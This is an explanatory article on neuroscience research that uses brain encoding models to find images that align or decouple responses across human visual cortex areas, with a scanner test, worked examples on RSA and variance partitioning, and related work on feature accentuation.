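| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
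| 3 and 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **RSA score with V1** | | **−1** | **0** |

In the reversed case, V4 responds most differently to the pairs that V1 responds to most similarly. Changing the signs of V1's similarities gives V4's exactly, so the two areas still draw the same distinctions among the photographs. In the unrelated case, V1's similarities don't predict V4's. For example, V1's responses to photographs 1 and 2 are as similar as its responses to 1 and 3, but V4's responses are similar for one of these pairs and dissimilar for the other.

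The program therefore ranks sets by the absolute value of the correlation, so a set with a correlation of −0.30 ranks below one with a correlation of 0.05. Gifford and Cichy had already set this target, r = 0, in 2024.

The multivariate baseline also comes from a million random draws, this time of 50 photographs each. The program calculates the RSA score of every draw and keeps the set whose score is closest to the average. A baseline is necessary because two visual areas usually have related patterns of similarity even when the photographs are chosen at random. An RSA score of 0.8 would be notable if random sets typically scored 0.3, but not if they typically scored 0.75. Because the baseline is an actual set of photographs and not just an average score, the team could also show it to people in the scanner.

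### Testing the images on a person left out

The most extreme results in a large collection tend to be exaggerated. If each predicted response is the true response plus a random error, the photographs at the top of a list of 73,000 will include many whose errors happened to raise their scores. The same predictions therefore can't be used to judge how well the search worked.

Gifford and colleagues dealt with this by selecting photographs using the average predictions for seven people, then measuring the effect in the predictions for the eighth. If the eighth person's model makes different errors, the selected photographs gain no advantage from errors in the other seven models. The team did this eight times, leaving out a different person each time, and chose the baseline photographs in the same way.

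This tests whether a result carries over from seven people's models to the model of an eighth. An error that all eight models share would carry over too, and only new brain measurements could reveal it. The team ran the search again using all eight people's models to choose the photographs that they examined by eye and later showed in the scanner.

The generated images were tested less than the photographs. The generative search averaged the predictions for all eight people, so no one was held out to test the images on, and participants in the later scanner experiment saw only photographs. The generated images can suggest which features matter in the photographs, but their own effects on V1 and V4 are still predictions.

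The team first tested each person separately for a significant effect, comparing the responses to the selected and baseline photographs with 100,000 random shufflings of the data and correcting for the number of tests. They then counted how many people showed a significant effect and calculated how likely that count would be if nobody in the population had the effect. With a 5% chance of a false positive in each person, the probability of three or more positives among eight people is about 0.6%. For two or more it is 5.7%, which is slightly too high to be significant.

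Three people out of eight are therefore enough for a significant result. Such a result is good evidence that some people in the population have the effect, but not that most do. The number of people who showed the effect is often more informative than the significance level.

The team also repeated the photograph searches using the same models but different photographs, in case the results depended on one collection of images. They replaced the 73,000 photographs with 50,000 from ImageNet and then with 26,107 from THINGS, a collection of pictures that each show a single object in the centre.

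The researchers trained 28 new models on scans of seven other people, who had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects, scenes and materials, and used these models to search the original 73,000 photographs. This is a stronger check, because the new models were trained on different brains and different images. It covered only V1 to V4, since the new dataset doesn't mark out all of the later areas, and it was weakest for V4. Three of the seven people had 20 or fewer usable V4 voxels, and one of those three had 12 only after the researchers relaxed the noise limit.

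## What the search found across visual cortex, and the scanner test

Gifford and colleagues ran the three searches on V1 to V4, extended the photograph searches to four later areas, and then showed some of the photographs to new people in a scanner. All results before the scanner test are predictions by encoding models.

### From V1 to V4

The four visual areas form six pairs. Using average responses, Gifford and colleagues found photographs that aligned or decoupled most of these pairs, with a significant effect in at least three of the eight people. Using response patterns, they found sets of photographs that aligned and decoupled all six pairs in at least seven of the eight.

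As with V1 and V4, the average responses of the areas in every pair were highly correlated across all 73,000 photographs.

V1 to V4 form a hierarchy in which higher areas respond later and to more complex features. If areas further apart have less in common, they should be easier to decouple and harder to align. To test this, the team measured distance as the number of steps between areas, so V1 and V2 are one step apart and V1 and V4 are three.

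| Measure | Change as the areas get further apart | People, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from baseline, photographs that drive one area and suppress the other | Grew | At least 4 |
| Shift from baseline, photographs that suppress both | Shrank | 7 |
| Shift from baseline, photographs that drive both | Did not shrink | – |
| Correlation of average responses, all photographs | Fell | 8 |
| RSA score, decoupling and baseline sets | Fell | At least 5 |
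| RSA score, aligning sets | Did not fall | – |

Gifford and colleagues suggest that the aligning sets showed no trend because their scores were already close to the maximum at every distance.

The clearest trend is the falling correlation, which appeared in all eight people and can be measured without the search. The search adds photographs that give clues to how the areas differ.

The trends are unlikely to be explained by the models' lower accuracy for later areas, which could make two areas look less alike than they are. Accuracy hardly changes with the distance between the two areas. On average, the models capture 68% of the explainable variance for pairs of neighbouring areas, 67% for pairs two steps apart and 66% for V1 and V4. But V1 and V4 are the only pair three steps apart, so the far end of every trend depends on that one comparison.

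The team got similar results with photographs from ImageNet and THINGS, and with the models trained on seven other people's scans.

### Fine texture for V1, objects for V4

The team looked most closely at V1 and V4. The table describes the photographs they selected by average response and the images they generated, ten for each condition.

| Condition | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
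| Drive V1, suppress V4 | Finely detailed backgrounds, such as green vegetation | An even pattern of fine detail |
| Drive V4, suppress V1 | One or more objects on a smooth background, such as a plane in the sky | Several small object-like shapes on a plain background |
| Drive both | Cluttered food in warm colours | Many small object-like shapes packed together |
| Suppress both | Empty skies | Plain white |

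The baseline photographs had no consistent pattern.

Vegetation has fine detail, but it is also green and usually outdoors, so the first row alone doesn't show which of these properties matters. Searches through other libraries did not always return vegetation, planes or food, but they again returned combinations of fine detail and objects. Gifford and colleagues conclude that the subjects of the photographs merely correlate with the features that control the responses.

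The generated images support the same conclusion, but they are less independent than they appear. All ten runs for each condition used the same generator and encoding models, so a bias in either could appear in every image. The plain white image also has an obvious advantage in a search that rewards small files. The photographs of empty skies are useful support here, because the search that selected them ignored file size.

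Earlier studies of single areas had linked V1 to fine detail and V4 to object-like shapes. The search recovered both preferences without anyone specifying them in advance, which is reassuring about the method. It also predicts that the same vegetation that drives V1 pushes V4 below its baseline.

The images that drive both areas combine fine detail with objects and show no further feature that both prefer. This complicates the idea that aligned responses indicate shared content.

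### How a plain sky aligns two areas

When the team searched by response pattern, they found quite different photographs. The 50 that best aligned V1 and V4 often had a plain upper half, usually sky. Such photographs were less common in the baseline set, and the decoupling set did not show this tendency.

This happens because V1 and V4 are both retinotopic, meaning that each contains a map of the visual field in which neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring parts of the view. In both areas, a plain sky produces little response in the voxels that cover the upper part of the view, while objects lower down keep the other voxels active.

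The next table gives an invented example in which each area has two voxels for the upper part of the view and two for the lower part.

| Photograph | V1, upper | V1, lower | V4, upper | V4, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky above boats | −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Sky above houses | −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Bookshelf above bare floor | 1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
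| Branches above snow | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |

In V1, the patterns for the two sky photographs have a correlation of 0.6, as do those for the two without sky. Mixed pairs, with one photograph of each kind, have a correlation of −0.8. In V4, the correlation is 0.8 for the two matching pairs and −0.6 or −0.8 for the mixed pairs. The RSA score is 0.99. The average response to every photograph is 0 in both areas, so a search by average response would have no basis for selecting any of them.

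The real similarity matrices had the same structure. In both areas, correlations were strongly positive between two photographs with sky and strongly negative between a photograph with sky and one without.

Gifford and colleagues tested the explanation by dividing each area's voxels into those that respond to the upper part of the view and those that respond to the lower part. They divided V1 at the anatomical boundary between the two halves of its map, and divided V4 by hand using earlier mapping scans. For the aligning photographs that contained sky, the upper-view voxels responded less than the lower-view voxels in both areas in at least five of the eight people. For those without sky, the pattern reversed in at least seven people.

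These tests used the models' predictions and the same photographs that had suggested the explanation. They show convincingly why the score was high, but they are not independent evidence about the brain, because each model had already learned which part of the view each of its voxels responds to. A set split between photographs with plain upper halves and ones with plain lower halves would probably align any two areas that contain a similar map of the view, which could be why the aligning scores stayed high even for areas three steps apart.

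The decoupling photographs for V1 and V4 had no visible pattern in common, and their similarities were closer to zero in both areas. Gifford and colleagues suggest that many features contribute to the difference between the areas and that none dominates. The RSA score may also be low because similarities near zero leave little variation for the two areas to share, and small prediction errors can hide whatever relationship remains. A low score can therefore come from removing strong contrasts that both areas respond to, such as sky against no sky, without adding anything that only one of them responds to.

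### Faces, bodies and scenes

Of the four later areas, the EBA and FFA respond mainly to bodies and faces, and the PPA and RSC respond mainly to scenes. The team again found some photographs that aligned the areas and others that decoupled them. The effects were significant in at least three of the eight people for average responses and in at least seven for patterns.

The researchers expected areas in the same group to be easier to align and harder to decouple, and the results matched. For average responses, the aligning photographs moved pairs of areas further from baseline when both were in the same group, and the decoupling photographs moved them further when the groups differed. Both differences were significant in at least four people. For response patterns, RSA scores were higher within groups for the aligning, decoupling and baseline sets, in at least three people. Results were similar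 with ImageNet and THINGS.

Average responses were strongly correlated within each group and negatively correlated between groups. Part of the negative correlation may come from how people take photographs. A close-up portrait leaves little room for scenery, and a wide view of a valley usually contains no large faces. An area that responds to faces and one that responds to scenery would therefore be negatively correlated across a photo library, even if neither suppresses the other. Chen and colleagues generated pictures that combine faces with buildings, which suggests that a single image can in principle drive both the FFA and the PPA.

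More surprisingly, the search decoupled areas within a group, such as the PPA and RSC, which both respond to scenes. Gifford and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect fine differences. But the RSC results are based on few voxels, with 27 or fewer in four of the eight people.

### A map of eight areas

Eight areas make 28 pairs, too many to take in one at a time, so the team summarised them with multidimensional scaling. This method places items on a flat map so that the distances between them match a table of differences as closely as possible. For average responses, the team represented each area as a list of 73,000 numbers, one per photograph. For patterns, they used the list of similarities between all pairs of photographs.

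Both maps showed the same three features:

- V1, V2, V3 and V4 lay at distances that matched their separation in the hierarchy.
- The EBA lay near the FFA, and the PPA near the RSC.
- V1 to V4 lay closer to one another than to the four later areas.

The software used straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which depends on how strongly areas respond as well as on whether they respond to the same things. For example, suppose area A gives responses of 1 and −1 to two photographs, area B gives 2 and −2, and area C gives 0 and 0. A is as far from B as from C, even though A and B's responses rise and fall together. Some of the spacing between areas could therefore reflect the size of their responses.

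The team then redrew the map using only the photographs chosen for a particular condition. With photographs that suppress V1 and drive V2, V1 ended up closer to V3 than to V2, and closer to the EBA and FFA than to its neighbours in the hierarchy. The chosen photographs disrupted one or two of the three features but never all three. Gifford and colleagues conclude that the relationships between areas vary around a typical arrangement.

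Some of this movement is guaranteed, because photographs selected for producing different responses in V1 and V2 will push the two areas apart on a map made from those photographs. Changes involving areas the search did not target, such as V1 ending up near the EBA and FFA, are more informative. The conclusion comes from comparing maps without a significance test, and each search controlled only two areas at a time. Gifford and colleagues note that a search over all eight areas at once might find arrangements much further from the typical one.

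### Six new people in the scanner

All the results Gifford and colleagues presented in 2024 came from simulated responses. For the published paper, they scanned six new people and tested only V1 and V4. They located the two areas in each person by showing moving bars and recording which part of the visual field each point on the cortex responded to.

Each person saw 150 photographs in each of two sessions. The first session tested average responses, with 25 photographs for each of the four conditions and 25 baseline photographs for each area. The second tested patterns, with 50 aligning, 50 decoupling and 50 baseline photographs. Participants saw each photograph six times in the first session and eight times in the second, for two seconds each time. To keep them attentive, the team asked them to press a button whenever the toy astronaut Buzz Lightyear appeared.

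In the second session, both results held. The aligning photographs gave higher RSA scores than the baseline set, and the decoupling photographs gave lower ones. In the first session, seven of the eight expected changes in average response were significant:

| Photographs chosen to | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive both | Rose | Rose |
| Suppress both | Fell | Fell |
| Drive V1, suppress V4 | Rose | Fell |
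| Drive V4, suppress V1 | Fell | No significant rise |

Every significant effect appeared in at least four of the six people. If nobody in the population had the effect, the chance of that many positive results would be below one in 10,000.

The scanner data supported only half of the predicted decoupling between V1 and V4. Photographs of fine texture activated V1 and suppressed V4, as predicted. Photographs of objects on smooth backgrounds suppressed V1 but did not reliably activate V4.

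Poor measurement of V4 alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the same voxels gave significant results in the other three conditions. The selection rule may have contributed, because its small margin let a photograph qualify mainly by suppressing V1. The V4 models were also less accurate, so a small predicted rise could easily fail to appear in the measured responses.

The generative search results did not predict this failure. The search reached its thresholds much sooner when driving V4 and suppressing V1 than when doing the opposite, so the condition that failed in the scanner was the easier one in the models. However, the search and the scanner test used different images.

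Before the scan, the team adjusted every photograph so that its average brightness matched the grey screen behind it. Otherwise, a sky and a hedge might have produced different responses because the sky was brighter, not because the hedge had more detail. The adjustment doesn't rule out contrast as the explanation, since contrast is much higher in a hedge. It also makes an empty sky look much like the blank screen, apart from its colour, so low responses in the "suppress both" condition are not a demanding test of the models.

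The recordings were less sensitive than the ones used to build the models. The new scanner had a magnetic field of 3 tesla, compared with 7 for the Natural Scenes Dataset. Some participants had no voxels that met the original reliability standard, so the team lowered the minimum ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's from 0.5 to 0.4. This left 35 to 283 V1 voxels and 25 to 173 V4 voxels per person in the first session. Many effects still appeared, in people whose data had not been used to build the models, which is strong evidence that the selected photographs work.

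The scanner test is weaker evidence about why the photographs work, because fine texture in photographs comes with particular colours and subjects, and the team did not show anyone the generated images, which isolate the features. The other 27 pairs of areas have not been tested in living brains, so the results for faces, bodies and scenes and the map of eight areas are still predictions.

The original article also had a plotting error that shifted the data points below the axis in one graph of average responses in the scanner. *Publisher Correction* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graph in November 2025 and changed none of the findings, but anyone reading values from the graph should use the corrected version.

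### Follow-up work to 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated the scanner test by December 2026. When Gifford presented the team's model library, BERG, in May 2026, the abstract published by the Vision Sciences Society mentioned only the 2025 experiment as validation of the search.

The library makes a partial replication easier. According to BERG's *Promoting in silico neuroscience*, the team has added another encoding model fitted to the Natural Scenes Dataset, built by the winner of a 2023 prediction contest. Searching with that model could show which results depend on the original network. In December 2025 the team also added models fitted to other fMRI scans, to magnetic recordings from outside the head, and to the spikes of neurons in the ventral stream. Researchers could use the spike models to check whether the photographs that separate two areas in fMRI also separate them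 in the firing of neurons.

The closest new evidence from living brains comes from the BrainDiVE experiment on two face areas, which used generated images instead of the photographs used in the 2025 scanner test. Henderson and colleagues have since released it as a preprint, *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026), adding that images made for an area exaggerate particular simple and intermediate visual properties. They take this to mean that areas known for a category, such as faces, respond to continuous features as well as to the category. The experiment used a different method and studied different areas, so it doesn't fill the gap for V1 and V4.

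## Do aligned or decoupled responses show shared or unique content?

The scanner test showed that chosen photographs can align the responses of V1 and V4 and, for the most part, decouple them. Using this result to infer what the two areas represent requires an assumption. Gifford and colleagues treat images that align two areas as evidence of shared content, and images that decouple them as evidence of unique content, though they add that the assumption "is not a given".

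### Why a search might reveal content

Ordinary scenes can hide a difference between two areas. Suppose area A responds only to texture and area B only to objects. In an invented library of 100 photographs, the two features usually occur together:

| Photographs | Texture | Object | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

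Across the library, the two areas' responses have a correlation of 0.6, although no feature drives both. As with V1 and V4, ranking the photographs by the difference between the responses reveals the exceptions, which here are textures without objects at one end and objects without texture at the other. Chen and colleagues argue that searches over several areas with generated images can separate shared from area-specific preferences, including for combinations of features that are hard to find in photographs.

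The experimental design also supports the inference. When researchers choose the images, nothing else should influence both the choice and the brain's response, so a difference in response is an effect of the image. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for brain recordings in general. The argument shows that the image caused the difference, but not which property of the image was responsible.

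V1 and V4 provide some practical support, since the search separated them by features that earlier studies had already linked to each area.

### Alignment without shared content

In the invented library, a search for photographs that drive both areas returns the 40 textured objects. Each contains one feature that drives A and another that drives B. The images that drove both V1 and V4 similarly combined fine detail with objects. Gifford and colleagues reason that if alignment revealed shared content, these images should have contained features to which the two areas respond alike. They conclude that their assumption failed for aligning average responses, but held for decoupling them and for both searches by response pattern.

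They suggest that this failure may also explain why photographs chosen to drive both areas worked as well for distant pairs of areas as for neighbouring ones. Two areas with little in common can still respond strongly to the same photograph if it contains something that drives each of them. The images of faces with buildings that Chen and colleagues generated for the FFA and the PPA are probably another example.

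Gifford and colleagues found the problem by comparing the aligning images with the decoupling ones, but this method depends on someone recognising the features by eye. Varying the features separately is a firmer check. An experimenter could make four versions of one picture: with only texture, with only an object, with both and with neither. In the example, adding texture raises A's response by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, whether or not the object is there. Adding the object raises B's response by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, with or without texture. A shared feature would raise both responses.

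### Variance partitioning

When researchers can't show new images, they can try to separate the features statistically in responses they already have. Variance partitioning compares how well different sets of features predict the responses of one area. It is useful for natural images because correlated features can confound each other (Lin, Naselaris and colleagues, 2024, *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*).

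Suppose half the variance in each area's measured responses to the 100 photographs is noise. Models that use texture, objects or both would then explain these shares of the variance:

| Features in the model | Variance explained in A | Variance explained in B |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 50% | 18% |
| Objects | 18% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Objects appear to explain 18% of the variance in A, even though A doesn't respond to them. The reason is that objects and texture have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.6² × 50% is 18%. A feature's unique share is the amount of explained variance that the joint model loses without it. For area A:

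- unique to texture = both − objects = 50% − 18% = 32%
- unique to objects = both − texture = 50% − 50% = 0%

The remaining 18% could come from either feature. In B the unique shares are reversed, so the analysis provides no evidence that either feature drives both areas. Researchers often call the ambiguous 18% "shared variance", meaning that two features predict the same part of one area's responses, not that two areas respond to the same feature.

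In practice, a unique share can be negative. A joint model has more weights to fit from the same data, so it may predict new responses worse than a simpler model does. If the joint model for A explained only 47%, the unique share of objects would be −3%. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a separate model to each set of features and taking a weighted average of the predictions. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the averaged predictions were at least as good as the best single model's, while putting all the features into one model often made predictions worse.

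Unique shares can also come out too large, because correlated predictors can inflate the variance that a joint model explains (*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*). The method also covers only the features a researcher has thought to include, so it works better for testing what a search has found than for replacing the search.

### When the simplest image helps

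Some areas do share a feature, and a search for the simplest image may find it. Suppose A and B from the earlier example also respond to the colour red. The table shows three invented images.

| Image contains | A | B | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and an object | 1 | 1 | 90 kilobytes |
| A red patch | 1 | 1 | 20 kilobytes |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 100 kilobytes |

A search that only adds the two responses picks the third image, and a viewer couldn't tell from it which feature drives both areas. The generative search of Gifford and colleagues, with its threshold set to 1, would pick the red patch, which has the smallest file. The file-size criterion helps here because one shared feature can drive both areas in place of two separate ones.

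It doesn't always help. If red raised each response by only 0.5, the patch alone would fall short of the threshold, and the search would return texture with an object instead. It would also do so if the shared feature took up more file space than the other two together. With a threshold of 1.5, the image would need all three features.

When the search returns a combination of features, that is evidence against a shared feature that is both strong and simple, but not against weaker or more complex ones. V1 and V4 are an example, since even the simplest images that drove both areas contained many small object-like shapes packed together. One could also describe those images as having a single feature that drives both areas, a high density of contours. Varying contour density separately from the shapes the contours form would help decide between the two descriptions.

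A feature may also seem shared because of an error in the encoding models. A second encoding model might expose this error. If the second model predicted that the red patch raises A by 1 but B by only 0.1, the claim that red drives B would be in doubt.

### One feature with opposite effects

Decoupling can be just as misleading. Toneva and colleagues give the example of on-centre and off-centre cells in the retina. When a small light flashes in the middle of their shared receptive field, the on-centre cell fires more and the off-centre cell fires less. Their responses are decoupled even though the same feature causes both changes. The neurons that Karantzas and colleagues studied in V1 and V4 often had similarly opposed preferences.

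The same could happen with whole areas. In the next invented example, each area has three voxels, and every response in B is the response in A with its sign changed.

| Amount of the feature | A's voxels | A's average | B's voxels | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Medium | −1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| High | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −3, −1, −2 | −2 |

A search by average response decouples these areas perfectly. The image with a high amount of the feature drives A and suppresses B, and the image with a low amount does the reverse. But A's response is just B's with the signs changed, so neither area carries information that the other lacks. Their similarity matrices are also identical, which gives an RSA score of 1. In both areas, the correlation between patterns is 0.5 for low and medium, −0.5 for low and high, and −1 for medium and high.

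Toneva and colleagues propose two measures that would detect this case. Zone generalisation is the correlation between the predictions of an encoding model fitted to one area and the measured responses of another. In the example, it would be −1 without noise, whereas it would be about 0 if B ignored the feature. Zone residuals are what is left of A's responses after removing everything that B's responses predict, and they are tested for consistency across people. In the example, B's responses would predict all of A's, so nothing would be left.

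In their simulations, making the two areas more or less alike changed zone generalisation but hardly changed the accuracy of the encoding models. The team then analysed scans of people watching films, 90 in one dataset and six in another. Features from a language model predicted activity in 34 language regions, but some regions, such as the left posterior temporal gyrus and the left angular gyrus, responded to those features differently from each other. Predicting two areas well from the same features therefore does not show that they respond alike.

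Correlated features remain a problem with these measures. In the library of textures and objects, zone generalisation would be 0.6 without noise, even though no feature drives both areas. Zone generalisation is more informative on images in which the features vary independently.

A single feature with opposite effects can't fully explain the results for V1 and V4. If it did, no image could drive both areas or suppress both, and the search found images that do each. But two features could produce all four conditions without either feature belonging to one area:

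- A = contrast + fineness of detail
- B = contrast − fineness of detail

High contrast drives both areas and low contrast suppresses both. Fine detail drives A and suppresses B, and coarse detail does the reverse. Both areas respond to both features, so neither feature is unique to one area.

To rule this out, an experimenter could add fine detail to a plain image, keeping contrast constant, and check whether B's response falls. It is not enough that the search "suppressed" B, because the baseline is B's average response to random photographs. In the library of textures and objects, that average is 0.5. B's response to a photograph with texture and no object is 0, which counts as suppression even though the texture has no effect on B.

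### Three meanings of "shared"

"Shared" has three senses in these examples. Two areas may have the same driving feature, so that adding it raises both responses. They may carry the same decodable information, so that one can recover the same facts about the image from either. Or they may have the same geometry, meaning their similarity matrices match.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the second sense a strict definition:

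I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here X is the input, Z₁ and Z₂ are the two responses, and I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X once Z₁ is known. The areas with opposite signs meet this definition and have the same geometry, but the feature drives one area and suppresses the other.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that what each neuron responds to determines the representational geometry, but that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. If response patterns are points in a space with one axis per neuron, rotating all the points together changes what each neuron responds to but not the distances between the points.

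Two areas can also carry the same information with different geometry. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four model neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. The test images show four directions with the same spacing. If the preferred directions match the ones shown, each image activates one neuron, and no two patterns overlap. If the preferred directions all shift by 45 degrees, each image activates two neurons, and patterns for neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.5, measured by the dot product (multiplying the two patterns neuron by neuron and adding up the results). A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

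Areas driven by the same features can still differ in geometry. Suppose A has one unit for texture and one for objects, while B has nine identical units for texture and one for objects. Differences in texture then affect B's similarity matrix much more than A's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly concludes that closely matched tuning in neural networks does not guarantee a high RSA score without a further condition, such as a limit on redundant units.

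The next table shows what each kind of search can detect.

| Search | Same driving feature | Same decodable information | Same geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive both averages, or suppress both | Only after varying the features separately | Not tested | Not tested |
| Drive one average, suppress the other | Shows that some features affect the averages differently | Not tested | Not tested |
| High RSA score | Not tested | Suggested for the chosen images | Shown for the chosen images |
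| RSA score near zero | Not tested | Not tested | Shows a difference on the chosen images, if the matrices are reliable |

A high RSA score suggests shared information because the geometry of responses is related to what can be decoded from them. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), some common measures of similarity amount to the average agreement between linear decoders trained on the two systems. This link is looser for the matrices used by Gifford and colleagues, since correlating two patterns ignores each pattern's overall strength. Training a probe for the same property on each area is a more direct test.

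RSA also gives the most weight to whatever varies most. *Representation biases* (2025) describes experiments in which networks trained only on hard tasks looked less similar to other networks trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier ones. It attributes such results to the larger share of variance that easy features take up. Gifford and colleagues recognise that their own search has a related limit, since it mainly exploits dominant features when there are any. The plain skies that aligned V1 and V4 show that the two areas share a strong response to where the detail lies in a picture. The areas could also share other features that contribute too little to the score for the search to select them.

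### What a score near zero can mean

An RSA score depends on which items a researcher compares as well as on the two systems. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of items matters for speech. They scored how closely various audio representations matched the acoustic arrangement of vowels, and found that trained speech and audio models scored about 0.05 higher than simpler acoustic features. Between two random sets of five English vowel categories, this gap differed by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect. A search for decoupling uses the same sensitivity to item choice by deliberately choosing a set with a low score.

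To see how a set of images can lower the score, suppose the similarities in each area's matrix vary for three independent reasons: a feature that both areas respond to, features specific to that area, and noise. The expected RSA score is the variance from the shared feature divided by the total variance. Reliability is the expected correlation between matrices from two separate recordings of the same area, and it equals the variance from everything except noise divided by the total. The table uses invented variances.

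| Set of images | Shared | Specific | Noise | RSA score | Reliability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Shared feature nearly constant | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| All features nearly constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The second and third sets both seem to decouple the areas. In the second, the areas really arrange the images differently, because their specific features produce most of the structure. Both areas still respond to the shared feature, but the search chose images where it barely changes, which hides that response. In the third set, the matrices are mostly noise, so any real relationship or difference between the areas is hard to detect.

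The corrected score divides the RSA score by √(reliability of A × reliability of B). *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) applies the same correction to comparisons between animals. In this example, the corrected score separates the second set from the third. With real data, a reliability of 0.17 would make the corrected score very uncertain, and it would be sensible to conclude that the images aren't enough to answer the question.

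The photographs that decoupled the patterns of V1 and V4 need this check, because they also brought the similarities closer to zero. Each photograph was shown eight times in the scanner, so it is possible to make two matrices per area, each from four showings, and test how well they match.

Predicted responses need a different test because a model predicts the same response to an image every time. Researchers can compare matrices from newly trained models or from models of different people. For a single network, *Geometric Stability* (2026) proposes comparing matrices made from different subsets of the network's units.

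A reliable matrix can still be wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski describe a program for measuring speech resonances that could make the same octave error in every recording. Both halves of the data would then agree, so the reliability score would stay high. Similarly, an error shared by the encoding models for V1 and V4 could make their matrices reliable and closely aligned.

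## Why a model that predicts well may steer badly, 2025 to 2026

Errors in an encoding model can do more harm when a program uses the model to design new images. The program changes an image in whatever way raises the predicted response, even if the brain's actual response would not change. Researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict responses to held-out photographs. Several recent studies suggest that a good score on this test is a poor guide to whether a model can be used to control the neurons whose responses it predicts.

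### Accentuating a photograph

Much of the evidence comes from feature accentuation, a technique for showing what a component responds to in one particular photograph. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start the search from the photograph instead of from noise, and look for

x\* = arg max [a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖]

Here x₀ is the original photograph, a(x) is the component's response to the altered image x, and h(x) is the activity in an earlier layer of the same network. The second term is a penalty that grows as h(x) moves away from h(x₀), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the sign of a(x) produces an image that suppresses the component.

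When closeness was measured in pixels, the program added only faint patterns spread over the whole picture. When it was measured at an early layer, the program mostly exaggerated details already there, and at a late layer, it added new objects. The program needs no image generator. It adjusts spatial frequencies instead of single pixels, and at each step it averages the score over 16 randomly cropped and noisy versions of the image, so a change that works only for one exact framing raises the average only a little.

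Geirhos and colleagues had found that ordinary visualisations activate much of a network differently from photographs. Hamblin and colleagues ran the same kind of check on accentuated images. On average, the activations from these images resembled those from photographs of the target class more closely than the photographs' activations resembled one another.

But a large change doesn't show that the feature was in the photograph. A picture of an iguana changed a great deal when accentuated for the "school bus" output, even though the original picture had suppressed that output. A photograph that already suits the component hardly changes. The team therefore suggests showing the changes only in regions that contributed to the original response.

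### A trial on two scene areas

In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to models of human brain areas. They predicted each voxel's response from a weighted sum of 4,096 AlexNet features, then averaged the weights over an area's voxels to get the area's encoding axis, the direction in feature space along which its predicted response rises fastest. They fitted the models to data from two people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 500 photographs for each.

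In a photograph of people in a room, accentuation for the FFA, a face area, exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Accentuation for the PPA, a scene area, erased the people and emphasised the walls.

The team then tried to raise the PPA's response while lowering that of the other scene area, the RSC. The two areas' axes were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92 in one person and 0.82 in the other. The program altered photographs along the difference between the axes. In the second person's models, the predicted response rose in the PPA and fell in the RSC on average, but the effect was small, and the team did not scan anyone to test it.

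### Two networks that predict equally well

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested accentuated images on living neurons. They recorded from face-selective patches of inferotemporal (IT) cortex in two macaques and fitted models to the neurons' responses to 800 photographs. One set of models used features from a standard ResNet-50, and the other used features from a robust version of it. The two sets predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well.

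The team took the five most reliable recording sites in each animal and ten starting photographs. They made a series of 11 images from each photograph that a model predicted would raise a site's firing in steps, from below its response to the original photograph to above it. They showed the images to the monkey the next day and correlated the measured responses with the intended steps.

| Animal | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
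|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The robust model's images tended to strengthen the contours of faces, while the standard model's images changed local textures such as hair and fur. Texture may help a model predict responses to photographs simply because faces and fur often appear together.

A correlation shows whether firing rose in the intended order, but not whether it rose by the intended amount. A neuron whose firing changed only a tenth as much as predicted could still have a correlation of 1.

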